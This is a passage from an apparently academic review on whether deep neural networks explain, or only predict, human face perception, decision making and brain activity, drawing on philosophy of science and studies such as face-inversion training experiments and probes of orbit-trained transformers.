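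The main objection is that the mapping between networks and brains is too permissive. Suppose a neuron's firing tracks the distance *e* between a face's eyes. No unit in the network does this, but one unit's activity equals *e* + *n*, where *n* is the length of the nose, and another's equals *e* − *n*. Half the sum of these activities is *e*, so a regression predicts the neuron's firing perfectly. But the regression adds the two activities together, and the network may never do so. With thousands of units, a regression can closely imitate many neurons in this way. Colaço and colleagues say it is "far from obvious" how such a weighted sum amounts to an equivalence between operations in the network and activities in the brain.

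Cao and Yamins can answer that brains differ from each other in the same way. One monkey may have a neuron for *e* where another spreads the information over two, and nobody concludes that they use different mechanisms to recognise faces. Some freedom in the mapping is legitimate, and comparisons between animals, like those in the 2025 study of inter-animal transforms, show how much.

This is a good but incomplete answer to the charge that anything goes. Biologists have independent grounds for thinking that two monkeys share a mechanism, since the animals share ancestry and development. A network shares neither with a monkey, so the case for a shared mechanism depends more on the mapping itself. The mapping would be more convincing if disabling matched parts of the network and the brain also had matching effects.

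### Leaving out what makes no difference

The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice think that a model can explain even if its parts correspond to nothing in the world. One of their examples is a computer model of a fluid in which identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. Water contains no such particles, but the model reproduces its large-scale patterns of flow. Batterman and Rice think the model explains these patterns because physicists can show that any system with a few basic features will flow this way, whatever it is made of. A minimal model, such as this one, has those features and little else.

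A minimal-model explanation of face inversion would list the few features that produce the effect and give evidence that the rest don't matter. A single network is almost useless here, because it has thousands of features and nobody can tell which of them produce it. A large family of networks that differ in known ways is much more informative.

*Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) trained such a family of 1,224 networks. They all had the same design, but their training photographs showed between 2 and 1,000 people, with 1 to 300 photographs of each person. Every photograph showed a White adult the right way up. The networks then judged whether two new photographs showed the same person. The score was the probability that a network rated a random pair of photographs of the same person as more alike than a random pair of different people,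 so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In networks trained on between 100 and 999 photographs, turning the faces upside down lowered the score by 0.018. The drop was 0.089 in networks trained on thousands of photographs and 0.18 in those trained on tens of thousands. It grew almost entirely because performance on upright faces improved, while performance on inverted faces stayed poor. Children show a similar pattern as they grow up. Among networks trained on 10,000 photographs in total, whether the photographs showed 50 people or 1,000 made no clear difference.

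So the amount of experience belongs on the list, but the way it is divided among people may not. That comparison used only five kinds of training set, three of them with a single network each. Guy and colleagues point out that people learn from moving faces, mostly without labels, and that infants see very few people, but see them very often. They call their result a "proof of principle", not a model of how the brain learns. A defender of the minimal-model reading would have to show that these differences between the networks and people are as irrelevant as the hexagonal grid is to water, and nobody has done that yet.

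At least one omitted detail may be important. The primary visual cortex maps an image roughly by angle and distance from the centre of gaze. A conference abstract, *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect*, argues that turning a face upside down disrupts the arrangement of its features on this map. A network trained on faces in this format recognised half of the familiar faces when they were upside down, while a standard network was close to guessing, unlike people. If this is right, experience explains why inversion impairs recognition, but an account that leaves out the map gets the size of the effect wrong.

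### Because the task requires it

Dolphins and tuna both have streamlined bodies, though their last common ancestor lived hundreds of millions of years ago. A biologist can explain the resemblance by saying that fast swimming requires such a shape, without describing how either animal grows. In an optimisation-based explanation like this one, a system has a trait because it has become good at some task, and good solutions to the task have the trait.

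Explanations of this kind used to be hard to test in psychology, since nobody can raise a person whose visual system has adapted to a different task. Nancy Kanwisher of MIT said in MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* that "'Why questions' are very difficult in science." But researchers can train networks on any task. In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) recommend training networks on different tasks and checking which networks develop the human trait.

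Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, did this for several well-known features of human face perception. People are bad at recognising inverted faces, they are worse at recognising faces of races they have seen less often, and their judgements of which faces look alike follow a characteristic pattern. Psychologists have long taken such findings as evidence that face recognition is special. These effects could be by-products of a visual system that categorises objects of all kinds, or they could result from getting good at telling individual faces apart.

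The team trained some networks to recognise individual faces and others to categorise objects. A third group learned both to categorise objects and to detect faces, which means noticing that a face is present without having to identify it. This third group was the important control because it had as much experience of faces as the networks trained to recognise them. The human-like features appeared only in the networks trained on face recognition. To develop these features, the networks evidently had to learn to tell faces apart, not just see many of them.

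The researchers also trained a network to distinguish between cars, and it became worse at recognising cars when they were upside down. Networks trained on inverted faces did better with inverted faces than with upright ones. These results suggest an explanation that applies not only to faces: any system that learns to make fine distinctions between things it always sees the same way up will have trouble when they are the other way up. Most people have this sort of expertise with faces.

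This is much better evidence than a high prediction score. Nobody trained the networks to be bad at inverted faces, and the control networks show that the effect does not appear in every network. Gupta and Dobs (2025) have since used the same strategy in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* to study why people see faces in clouds and electrical sockets. They hypothesise that this results from being good at recognising both faces and objects. Consistent with this, networks whose training included object categorisation represented such images more as people do.

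The face result is not entirely secure. It agrees with *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, which reports no inversion effect in a network whose training images contained no faces. But *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes five object-trained networks in which only the final layer was retrained to distinguish faces from objects. All five were worse at identifying a picture as a face when it was upside down, by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and none were worse with inverted objects.

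Part of the conflict arises because the human effect concerns recognising who somebody is, while this experiment measured whether the networks detected a face at all. The retrained layer had also learned from more than 12,000 photographs of faces, most of them presumably upright. However, Zhao and colleagues also retrained final layers to tell 1,000 people apart, and they conclude that face recognition can emerge from features learned on objects alone. It is still plausible that the inversion effect comes from learning to distinguish individuals, but it is less clear that the whole visual system has to adapt to faces for this to happen.

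Even if the result is secure, it can't show whether evolution or childhood adapted people to upright faces, because training a network compresses both into one procedure. Evidence from people points to both. Newborns prefer to look at upright faces, but Guy and colleagues cite the case of a man born with his head upside down who lacks the usual advantage in recognising them. The result also doesn't show how the brain recognises faces, since two good face recognisers may use different steps, just as dolphins and tuna both swim but move their tails in different directions.

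In a companion paper, Cao and Yamins try to connect the two questions by arguing that a difficult task has few good solutions, so a network and a brain that both solve it are likely to have similar mechanisms. Kanwisher seems to find the similarity between networks and brains more surprising, and told The Transmitter that it "so did not have to be". How far a task narrows down the possible mechanisms has to be tested empirically. Various models partly reproduce the monkey's face patches, which suggests that recognising faces does not narrow down the possible mechanisms very much.

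### Verbal and real disagreements

Cichy and Kaiser describe three ways in which a network might explain. The first, as in the face studies, is to explain a unit's behavior by its purpose, which is to help the network do its task. The second is to explain as ordinary mathematical models do. A network may have millions of weights, but researchers choose only a handful of things, such as its architecture, training data and objective. They understand these choices and can vary them one at a time, like the parameters of an equation. The third is to examine or damage a network after training to find out what its parts do.

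The comparison with mathematical models is only partly convincing. The noise term in the equation for the Horizon Task represents something that happens while a person is choosing, whereas a network's objective and training data represent something in its history. Varying the objective and data can show why a system turned out as it did, but finding out what happens during a choice still requires looking inside the system.

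Is this a disagreement about networks or about the word "explain"? Colaço and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a 2024 workshop in Paris and counts Craver among its authors, think that much of the debate is of the second kind. They offer five guidelines for telling the difference:

1. Define "explanation".
2. State which phenomenon needs explaining.
3. State which features of the model are supposed to explain it.
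4. Ask how much the model explains, since few models explain everything about a phenomenon.
5. Say what people must be able to understand, and which people.

The first guideline resolves some disputes. People who require an accurate description of causal structure will say that current networks don't explain vision, while people who are content with some insight into how images could be recognised may say that they do, though both might agree about every experiment. The second guideline resolves other disputes. A face network might explain why inversion is so disruptive without explaining how people read expressions, so a failure on expressions is no objection to a claim about inversion.

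Similarly, it is no objection that a network has far fewer units than the visual system has neurons, because nobody claims that the numbers match. Many researchers do claim that successive layers correspond to successive areas, so Sexton and Love's finding is an objection to that claim. Some networks' preference for texture over shape is also an objection, but only to those networks as explanations of how people categorise objects. Under the fourth guideline, a network's hierarchy can be informative even if its learning procedure is biologically implausible.

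The fifth concerns what people can understand. A researcher may not know how the network works, or may not know what the mapping from the network to the brain means. Progress on one question doesn't guarantee progress on the other.

Colaço and colleagues deliberately don't say whether networks explain the visual system. Their guidelines are helpful, but they may make the choice of definition seem less important than it is. A mechanistic explanation of face recognition could suggest a treatment for people who can't recognise faces, and an optimisation-based one probably couldn't. Two researchers who agree to use "explain" in different senses still have to decide which kind of explanation to spend years looking for.

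The claim that networks predict without explaining is too broad once these senses are separated. Task-trained networks can support optimisation-based explanations, as the face studies show, though the explanation comes from comparing networks and not from any one network's score. Behaviour-trained networks can't do this, because their human-like errors come directly from the training data. The claim is largely correct for these networks, which include many of the best predictors in psychology, until somebody works out how they work internally.

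### From computation to mechanism

Serre and Pavlick recommend working out what is going on inside the models. They compare current models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the movements of the planets well using circles upon circles that did not exist. More recently, researchers trained networks on simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. The networks predicted orbits very accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that they had not learned the laws. This is discouraging because the process that produced the data was simple and the researchers knew exactly what it was, whereas nobody knows what process produces human choices or the activity of the visual cortex.

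Serre and Pavlick find only limited signs of mechanism in the large models of brain activity. The learned weights of the model of the mouse's visual cortex partly reflect the types, shapes and connections of real neurons, although the model received none of this information directly. But sorting neurons into roughly the right types does not explain how a circuit of them computes anything. Larger models may not help, because brains developed under the constraints of evolution and growth, and there is no reason to expect a network that improves by taking in more data to develop in the same way.

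They put more hope in interpretability research, which tries to identify the computations inside networks by intervening on them. In one experiment, researchers gave a language model the word "good" and added a fixed list of numbers to its internal activity. The model produced the opposite, "bad". A different list made it produce the Spanish word, "bueno". The same lists worked in other contexts, so the model seems to represent a relation such as "opposite of" as a consistent direction in the space of its activity:

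activity for "good" + direction for "opposite" ≈ activity for "bad"

This could also be true of people. If it is, the difference between the brain's responses to "good" and "bad" should resemble the difference between its responses to other pairs of opposites, which researchers can test with brain imaging or electrodes. Serre and Pavlick call this one of the earliest testable predictions to come out of interpretability research. Researchers first intervene on the network to establish what it computes, then treat that finding as a hypothesis about people and test it in an experiment on people. If the experiment succeeds, the explanation rests on that result and no longer on the network's ability to predict.

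### What it would take to explain a decision

Language models can also give reasons for their predictions, which makes it more tempting to credit them with explanation. A model might predict that somebody will turn down a gamble and add that the person is afraid of losing money. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes predicting a choice correctly, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires an account that tracks what actually produced the choice. A model that predicts well and invents a plausible rationale has done only the first two.

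Fluent reasons are poor evidence of how a decision was made, even when people give them. In a 2005 experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then gave convincing reasons for a choice they had not made. Wang concludes that it is fair to demand more than fluent reasons from a language model, since psychologists already treat what people say about their decisions as data that need checking.

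Wang's standard for explanation has four parts. Researchers should name the factor that supposedly produced the decision, and show that the evidence would have been different for a system that only predicts decisions and generates stories about them. They should test the account with data suited to that factor, such as eye movements for a claim about attention. They should also limit their conclusion to the tasks and people they tested.

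Wang applies this to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A suitable test could use a pair of problems like these made-up ones. In the first, an experimenter gives people $200 and then offers a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100. In the second, people receive nothing in advance and choose between a sure $200 and a coin flip that pays $310 or $100. The possible final sums are the same in both problems.

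Suppose one person counts losses double. In the first problem, the coin flip is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −45, so this person refuses it. The second problem contains no losses, and the coin flip's average of $205 beats the sure $200, so the same person accepts. Another person dislikes risk in general and values each final sum at its square root. For this person, the coin flip is worth 0.5 × √310 + 0.5 × √100 = 13.8 in both problems and the sure amount is worth √200 = 14.1, so this person refuses the coin flip both times.

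The first problem alone can't distinguish these two people, and "afraid of losing money" would sound like a good explanation of either refusal. We can tell which account is right only by changing how the experimenter describes the money. If a language model attributed a refusal to loss aversion, its explanation would deserve some credit if the model also predicted, in advance, who would change their mind in the second problem. Even then, a model that had only learned the usual pattern of answers could make the same prediction, so Wang would also want a comparison with such a model.

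This standard also applies to hand-written theories. Prospect theory includes loss aversion in its equations, but a good fit to people's choices doesn't show that loss aversion produced them. The advantage of a hand-written theory is that researchers can see from its equations which factors to test, whereas with a network they first have to find a candidate factor. Wang accepts that a language model can supply a candidate, and would credit it with generating a hypothesis.

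## Understanding: whether a model that no one can read can still teach us something

An explanation can be correct even if nobody grasps it, but it gives a person understanding only if they can follow it. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of understanding. People with explanatory understanding know why something is the case, such as why a thunderstorm broke out. People with objectual understanding grasp how the parts of a subject are connected, and some of these connections may be mere correlations. A psychologist who knows that people choose more erratically when they have many plays left has some objectual understanding of such choices, even without knowing why people do this. Neither kind is the same as feeling that one has understood, since people also get that feeling from bad explanations.

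Networks are opaque, which means that their users cannot tell how or why the networks produce their outputs. Whether people can still understand the world better by using one depends on what kind of understanding they want and what exactly they don't know about the network.

### Opacity or the missing link

The philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks that opacity gets too much of the blame. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reconstruct her argument before attacking it. It goes roughly like this:

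1. People can understand something with a model without knowing how the model carries out its computations.
2. They do need a general idea of how the model works, but researchers already have that for networks.
3. Models give more or less understanding depending on link uncertainty, which is a lack of evidence that what a model has learned corresponds to what happens in its target.
4. So researchers who want to understand more with networks need better evidence about this link, and do not need to understand the networks themselves better than they do now.

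To support the first premise, Sullivan imagines a climate model that calculates factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A programmer can write this calculation in several ways, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which one the program uses. The same can be true of a whole model. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, residents on a checkerboard move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and the board ends up divided. It makes no difference whether a computer or a person moves the residents. For a long time, the open question was about the link, namely whether real neighbourhoods divide for this reason.

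On the second premise, Sullivan points out that researchers know how they trained and tested a network. They also have indirect tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the network's answer. On the third, she compares several models. Doctors had plenty of evidence linking the look of a mole to skin cancer before anyone trained a network to recognise melanoma. Another network, Deep Patient, predicts a range of diseases from electronic health records, but there is much less evidence about what connects those records to later illness.

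If Sullivan is right, psychologists who can't read a network that predicts risky choices should worry less about its weights than about whether the way people choose is at all like what the network does.

Räz and Beisbart accept that the link matters, but they reject the comparison with factorials. The rule for a factorial is easy to write down and covers every whole number, whereas nobody can write down the rule for recognising a handwritten digit. There are about 10²³⁶ possible pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, even if each pixel is either black or white, and the standard collection of examples has 70,000. Researchers know that a trained network gives the right answer for most of the examples they tested, but they can't state the function it computes in any shorter form. Schelling's model isn't comparable either, because he chose its rules himself and they are simple enough to reason about.

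One objection to saliency maps is that each map describes how the network responds to small changes in one picture, and a similar picture may produce a very different map. A more serious problem is that when Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested popular methods in 2018, several failed basic checks of whether their maps depended on what the network had learned.

Researchers also cannot fully explain why networks do so well on new examples. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels in a set of training pictures and found that networks could still learn them, so the networks must have memorised them. Yet networks with the same capacity to memorise do well on new pictures when they are trained on correct labels, and the statistical learning theory of the time could not explain why. Theorists have made progress since, mostly on simplified models.

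This matters because a network can predict well for the wrong reasons. In one case, a model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals had given those patients more intensive care, so sending them home would have been dangerous.

Sullivan could reply that the hospital model is a clear example of link uncertainty, because what it had learned did not correspond to how pneumonia kills people. Räz and Beisbart answer that discovering this requires finding out which features the model uses and how it combines them, which is learning about the model. The two kinds of ignorance are therefore hard to separate in practice. This seems right whenever researchers want to know about a process, but it is less convincing when they only want to know how much of people's behaviour is predictable.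 Luo and colleagues learned something about randomness in human choice from networks that nobody had interpreted, because they needed only the accuracy of the predictions.

### A possible explanation and an actual one

Sullivan also says that networks can provide how-possibly explanations. These describe something that could produce a phenomenon, whereas a how-actually explanation describes what does produce it. Schelling's model was at least a how-possibly explanation from the start, because it showed that fairly mild preferences about neighbours are enough to produce segregation.

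Räz and Beisbart doubt that how-possibly explanations help much, because they give a weaker form of understanding and some networks don't provide even that. According to Sullivan, Deep Patient shows how it is possible to predict disease. But a doctor can't learn from this how a disease could arise.

The networks that Guy and colleagues trained on faces do better by this standard, because they provide one possible explanation of how the human difficulty with upside-down faces could arise. The researchers found it by varying the networks' training, without having to read any of the networks. So opacity doesn't rule out how-possibly explanations, but someone has to design a comparison that yields one.

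Räz and Beisbart also agree that networks can point researchers towards ideas worth investigating. They call this an important role that deserves more attention, though a network can play it without being accurate. They conclude that opacity limits explanatory understanding, but that Sullivan's claim is plausible for objectual understanding.

### What it takes to understand a prediction

Beisbart's later paper asks exactly what is missing. He imagines scientists who have trained a network and obtained a correct prediction from it, but know little about how it works. For them to understand why the predicted thing is the case, he requires the following:

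- They have an explanation: an argument that leads to the fact in question, that contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and that leaves out irrelevant information.
- The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
- They accept it.
- They can work with it, for example to infer what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different.
- They have good reasons for accepting it.

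The made-up network that predicted a choice between a sure $3 and a coin flip for $8 shows how these conditions work. If the researchers know only its inputs and outputs, the best argument they can make is that the person faces these two options, that people choose as the network's function describes, and that this person will therefore probably take the coin flip. The middle step includes no cause or law and is only a claim that the network is right.

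But this network is small enough to read, and its hidden units compare the coin flip's average payoff with the sure amount. The researchers can therefore replace the middle step with "people compare the average payoff with the sure amount and tend to take the larger". This gives them a candidate explanation, from which they can infer that people will switch if the sure amount rises to $5. They can then test this explanation with experiments.

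Nobody knows how to make this replacement for a large network. The network may contain an explanation, but scientists can't state it, so they can't work with it or give reasons for accepting it in particular. In Beisbart's view, reducing link uncertainty would not necessarily help. Scientists could have excellent evidence that a network tracks the correlations in its target and still have no evidence that it contains an explanation.

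The scientists might rely on the network for the inferences by changing an input, running it again and seeing what happens. Beisbart replies that the understanding would then belong to the person and the computer together, which is not what most people mean when they ask whether we understand something.

He is more positive about running a model many times to find out which factors matter. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger did this with a machine-learning model of the Earth's temperature. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included the effect of human emissions. This is evidence that emissions are a cause of the warming, provided that no cause missing from the data changes along with them. To be confident of that, researchers must already know a fair amount about the climate. A psychologist who changed one payoff at a time in a network trained on people's choices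 would need similar background knowledge, although experimenters can at least set the payoffs themselves.

### Does accuracy cost understanding?

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, makes the stronger claim that in some areas the models that predict best will always give less understanding than the simpler ones they replaced. She judges understanding by intelligibility, a standard she takes from the philosopher Henk de Regt. By this standard, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation.

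Her first example concerns devices that read activity in the motor cortex and use it to move a cursor or a robotic arm. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron fires most when the person intends to move in that neuron's preferred direction. It represents each neuron as an arrow in that direction, with a longer arrow for faster firing, and adds up the arrows. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires 40 times a second and one that prefers "left" fires 10 times, the predicted movement is about 14 degrees left of straight down. Anyone can see without calculating that faster firing from the "left" neuron would turn the movement further left.

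The method also assumes that the preferred directions are spread evenly, which is false, but it worked surprisingly well for nearly three decades. Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, now move the cursor faster and more accurately, and are less affected by daily changes in the neurons' activity. But they are built without any stated assumption about what the neurons encode, so their builders can't say in advance how a change in firing will affect the cursor's movement.

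Chirimuuta describes a similar case in vision research. Early models of neurons in the retina and visual cortex added up the light falling on different parts of a small patch of the visual field. These models predicted responses to dots and bars quite well but responses to natural scenes badly. Deep neural networks predict both. One network trained only on recordings of neurons responding to images like television static even predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well.

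In both cases, she says, the older models were intelligible because scientists could draw them as circuits, knew their assumptions, could rely on outputs changing in proportion to inputs, and could write down the function. The networks lack all four advantages. Better tools for interpreting networks would not remove the trade-off, because the true function is so complicated that, even written out, it would have too many terms for anyone to understand it intuitively.

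The intelligible models are false, so it is odd to say that they give more understanding if understanding requires a largely true explanation. Chirimuuta accepts that a false model can give more understanding, and holds that understanding often depends on simplifying and even distorting a system until people can think about it. A critic could reply that the old models gave a true understanding of simple laboratory conditions and only an illusion of understanding elsewhere.

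Chirimuuta's argument is also partly about relative intelligibility. A complicated model may always be harder to grasp than a simple one, but it might still become clear enough to teach us something. The loss in accuracy from using a readable model can also be small. In risky choice, Peterson and colleagues eventually built one that predicted almost as well as their best network. Chirimuuta expects a trade-off between intelligibility and accuracy where the target is highly nonlinear and researchers want predictions outside the laboratory, though she doesn't claim it is universal. Much of psychology meets those conditions, but researchers have to measure the loss in accuracy case by case.

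The philosopher Florian Boge, whose work Beisbart discusses, has a different worry, which is that networks may let scientists discover things without being able to explain them. He separates two questions that opacity leaves unanswered, how a network learns and what it has learned, and thinks the second is the more serious obstacle. A network might find a real pattern that matches no concept scientists have. They could confirm that the pattern exists and still be unable to say what it is.

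Boge's main example is particle physics, where a network that learns without labels might flag collisions that fit no known particle. If existing theory could not account for these collisions, physicists would need new concepts to begin explaining them, and such concepts can take decades to develop. Boge presents this as a risk under particular conditions, not as something that has already happened. The risk may be greater in psychology than in physics, since psychologists agree less about which concepts to use.

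### Orbits without gravity

These arguments would be easier to judge with a network that models something scientists already understand completely. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides one. In the history of science, the motion of the planets was predicted before it was explained. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions very well by treating their orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to many other things.

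The team simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and between one and ten planets. They recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months, and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On held-out solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance.

To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers looked at how it learned new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, a system's state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine everything that happens next. The researchers created 100 small datasets in which each correct answer was a simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network a little further on each. They then gave the copies new examples. A network that relied on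 Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

A second test asked for the force on each planet. According to Newton, the force is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, and its predictions of the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in a larger set of 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the distance doesn't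 appear at all. A simple comparison model that received the true state led the search to Newton's law every time.

This result bears on Sullivan's argument in two ways. First, the network predicted the orbits very accurately, but a person who knew only the network would not understand why planets move as they do, so accurate prediction isn't enough to establish the link. Second, Vafa and colleagues found the problem by testing the network on new tasks, without reading its weights, which suggests that researchers can reduce link uncertainty while much of the opacity remains. Räz and Beisbart would point out, though, that these tests still only revealed a fact about the network.

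Newton's law is both easy to grasp and extremely accurate, so it avoids the trade-off that worries Chirimuuta. A complicated network can be the best predictor available even when a simple theory exists, so its complexity alone is not evidence that the mind lacks simple laws.

The network's failure is not inevitable, however. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of it to how Vafa's team encoded positions. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many earlier positions the network could use.

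A network given 100 earlier positions of a planet encoded the shape of its elliptical orbit almost perfectly, and the force less exactly. A network given only two positions encoded the force better than the shape, and a weighted sum of the activity in one layer explained 99.9 per cent of the variance in the force. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all that Newton's law requires. The network with the longer history was closer to Kepler's description of orbits than to Newton's law, but it made better predictions, so a researcher who chose between the two by accuracy alone would have picked the wrong one for learning about gravity.

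There are two reasons not to make too much of this success. First, Vafa and colleagues note that finding a quantity in a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it. Second, Liu and colleagues chose the limit of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law, then searched for force because they knew that it mattered. In an earlier case, a network recovered the law of gravitation after its designers had built in Newton's second and third laws, which Beisbart describes as "explanation in, explanation out". Nobody studying human choice knows what limit to impose or what quantity to search for, and this is close to the situation Boge fears.

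### Looking inside

Researchers have described parts of neural networks by their function, the way psychologists describe parts of the mind. Sam McGrath and colleagues, including Ellie Pavlick, review these studies in *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* (2024) and conclude that networks can inform theories of cognition. They point out that some enthusiasts and some sceptics both assume that nobody can describe the inside of a network in psychological terms. The enthusiasts say psychologists should give up their concepts because networks succeed without anything like them, while the sceptics say that networks' success is irrelevant to psychology for the same reason.

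If they are right, looking inside a network can supply what Beisbart says is missing, a description of what the network does that refers to its target and not to its units. Such a functional description would also weaken Chirimuuta's case, since it can leave out most of the terms in the full equation. But at first it describes only that network. The Transmitter's *Trading places* also warns that applying the methods of neuroscience to networks may not, on its own, bring anyone closer to understanding neural systems. Researchers who record from a network's units and map their responses could end up with as many unexplained measurements as they already have from brains.

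Vafa and colleagues' work on the board game Othello suggests what a useful description might look like. They trained networks on the moves from millions of games, without showing them the board, and the networks learned to choose legal moves at least about 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that they could read the positions of the pieces from such a network's activity, as if it kept track of the board. But when Vafa's team trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces, and its incorrect boards often allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had apparently kept enough information to work out which moves were legal but lost some other information about the board.

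That description is in terms of the game, so anyone who knows the rules can understand it without seeing the model's weights. Researchers had expected a different one, and would have missed this one if they had checked only for the concept they started with. It also suggests testing whether Othello players are more likely to confuse two positions when both allow the same moves.

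## Exploration: the argument that networks can be starting points for theory

Researchers do not take the network trained on Othello moves as an explanation of how people play, but its mistakes suggest an experiment on people. Using a model this way is called exploration. An exploratory model can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong about human cognition, because researchers use people, not the model, to test the hypotheses it suggests.

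### What an exploratory model can do

*The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Zednik and Boelsen, 2020) draws on a 2016 book by the philosopher Axel Gelfert to list four functions of exploratory models. A model can supply a starting point for inquiry, prove that something is possible in principle, offer a potential explanation of a phenomenon, or help researchers assess whether they have chosen a suitable target. The functions overlap, and one model can serve several.

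Children learn some words earlier than others, partly because adults say them more often. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) mentions networks trained to categorise and caption pictures, whose performance predicts the age at which children learn different words, even after allowing for how common the words are. This result isn't a theory of word learning, but researchers could use it as a starting point for one by asking, for example, whether children learn some words late because the things they name are hard to tell apart by sight.

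Research on reading aloud provides the best example of a proof of principle. English readers can pronounce "pint", which breaks the usual rule for its spelling, and an invented word like "zint", which they have never seen. The psychologist Max Coltheart used to argue that no single procedure could do both, so a reader needed a mental store of whole words for "pint" and a set of spelling-to-sound rules for "zint". David Plaut and James McClelland then reported that a network they had trained could read both kinds of word with one procedure. In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, Coltheart accepts that if they were right, only experiments on readers could settle whether people use one procedure or two. The network did not show how people read, but it cast doubt on Coltheart's argument that they could not be using a single procedure.

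Networks have also supplied potential explanations, including one for a reading disorder called deep dyslexia. After brain damage, a person with this disorder may read "peach" as "apricot" and also confuse words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot". In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice showed how one injury could cause both kinds of error. They damaged a network that had learned to get from a word's letters to its meaning, and it made both. The network had learned to settle into familiar meanings, as a ball rolls to the bottom of the nearest valley. Words that look alike start the ball in nearby places, and words with similar meanings have neighbouring valleys. Damage moves the ridges between the valleys, so the ball can end up in the valley of a word that looks similar or has a similar meaning.

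Vision scientists have often described the higher visual areas as a system for categorising objects, and so have compared them with networks trained to categorise. Doerig and colleagues describe networks trained instead to convert a picture into a numerical summary of a sentence about the whole scene. These networks predicted activity in large parts of the visual system better than the category-trained networks did. If the result holds up, researchers looking for a theory of object categorisation may have chosen too narrow a target.

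### The argument in steps

Cichy and Kaiser say that people who argue about the scientific value of networks often overlook exploration, though it is a basic use of models throughout science. Their case for networks goes roughly like this:

1. For many of the things that people can do, such as recognising objects, no adequate theory exists.
2. Some networks can do these things too, and they predict human behaviour and brain activity better than other models.
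3. Researchers can inspect and alter a network in ways that they cannot inspect or alter a person.
4. By doing so, they can arrive at new hypotheses and test them on people.
5. So a network can have scientific value even if it explains nothing.

The first premise fits object recognition well but is less plausible for risky choice, where psychologists already had plenty of theories. There, researchers used the network to find what those theories had missed. Oh and Gobet cite the study by Peterson and colleagues and another on a board game as cases where this approach worked.

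Premise 3 is the least controversial. Experiments on networks take far less time than experiments on brains, and so far they raise none of the same ethical concerns. A researcher can remove every connection of one type from a network and measure what changes, or retrain it from scratch on different data.

Cichy and Kaiser need the second premise only to support the claim that a network which does the task and predicts people well is a better place to look for ideas than one that doesn't. They don't need to infer that the network works the way people do. It could work quite differently, as the digital clock does from the clockwork one.

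The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, which is a claim about what happens in practice when researchers experiment on networks. If those experiments rarely led to hypotheses that survived tests on people, networks would be poor starting points even if the other premises were all true. The conclusion is also modest, since a network might have some scientific value and still not be worth the years and money that a laboratory spends on it.

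### From laboratory rats to trained networks

The idea that networks could lead to theories without being theories is older than deep learning. Michael McCloskey defended it in *Networks and Theories* (1991), when psychologists were arguing about much smaller networks. He compared networks to animal models. Researchers study rats partly because many experiments on people would be impractical or unethical, and then generalise from rats to people. McCloskey thought researchers could use networks in a similar way, with the added advantage of knowing a network's structure exactly.

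Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, objects that generalising from rats to people is reasonable only because the two species have similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history. Networks share neither with us. He imagines a historian who trains a network on the conditions that preceded past uprisings until it correctly "predicts" the French Revolution and the others. Its hidden units correspond to nothing in politics or economics, and Green doubts that the historian has learned anything about why revolutions happen.

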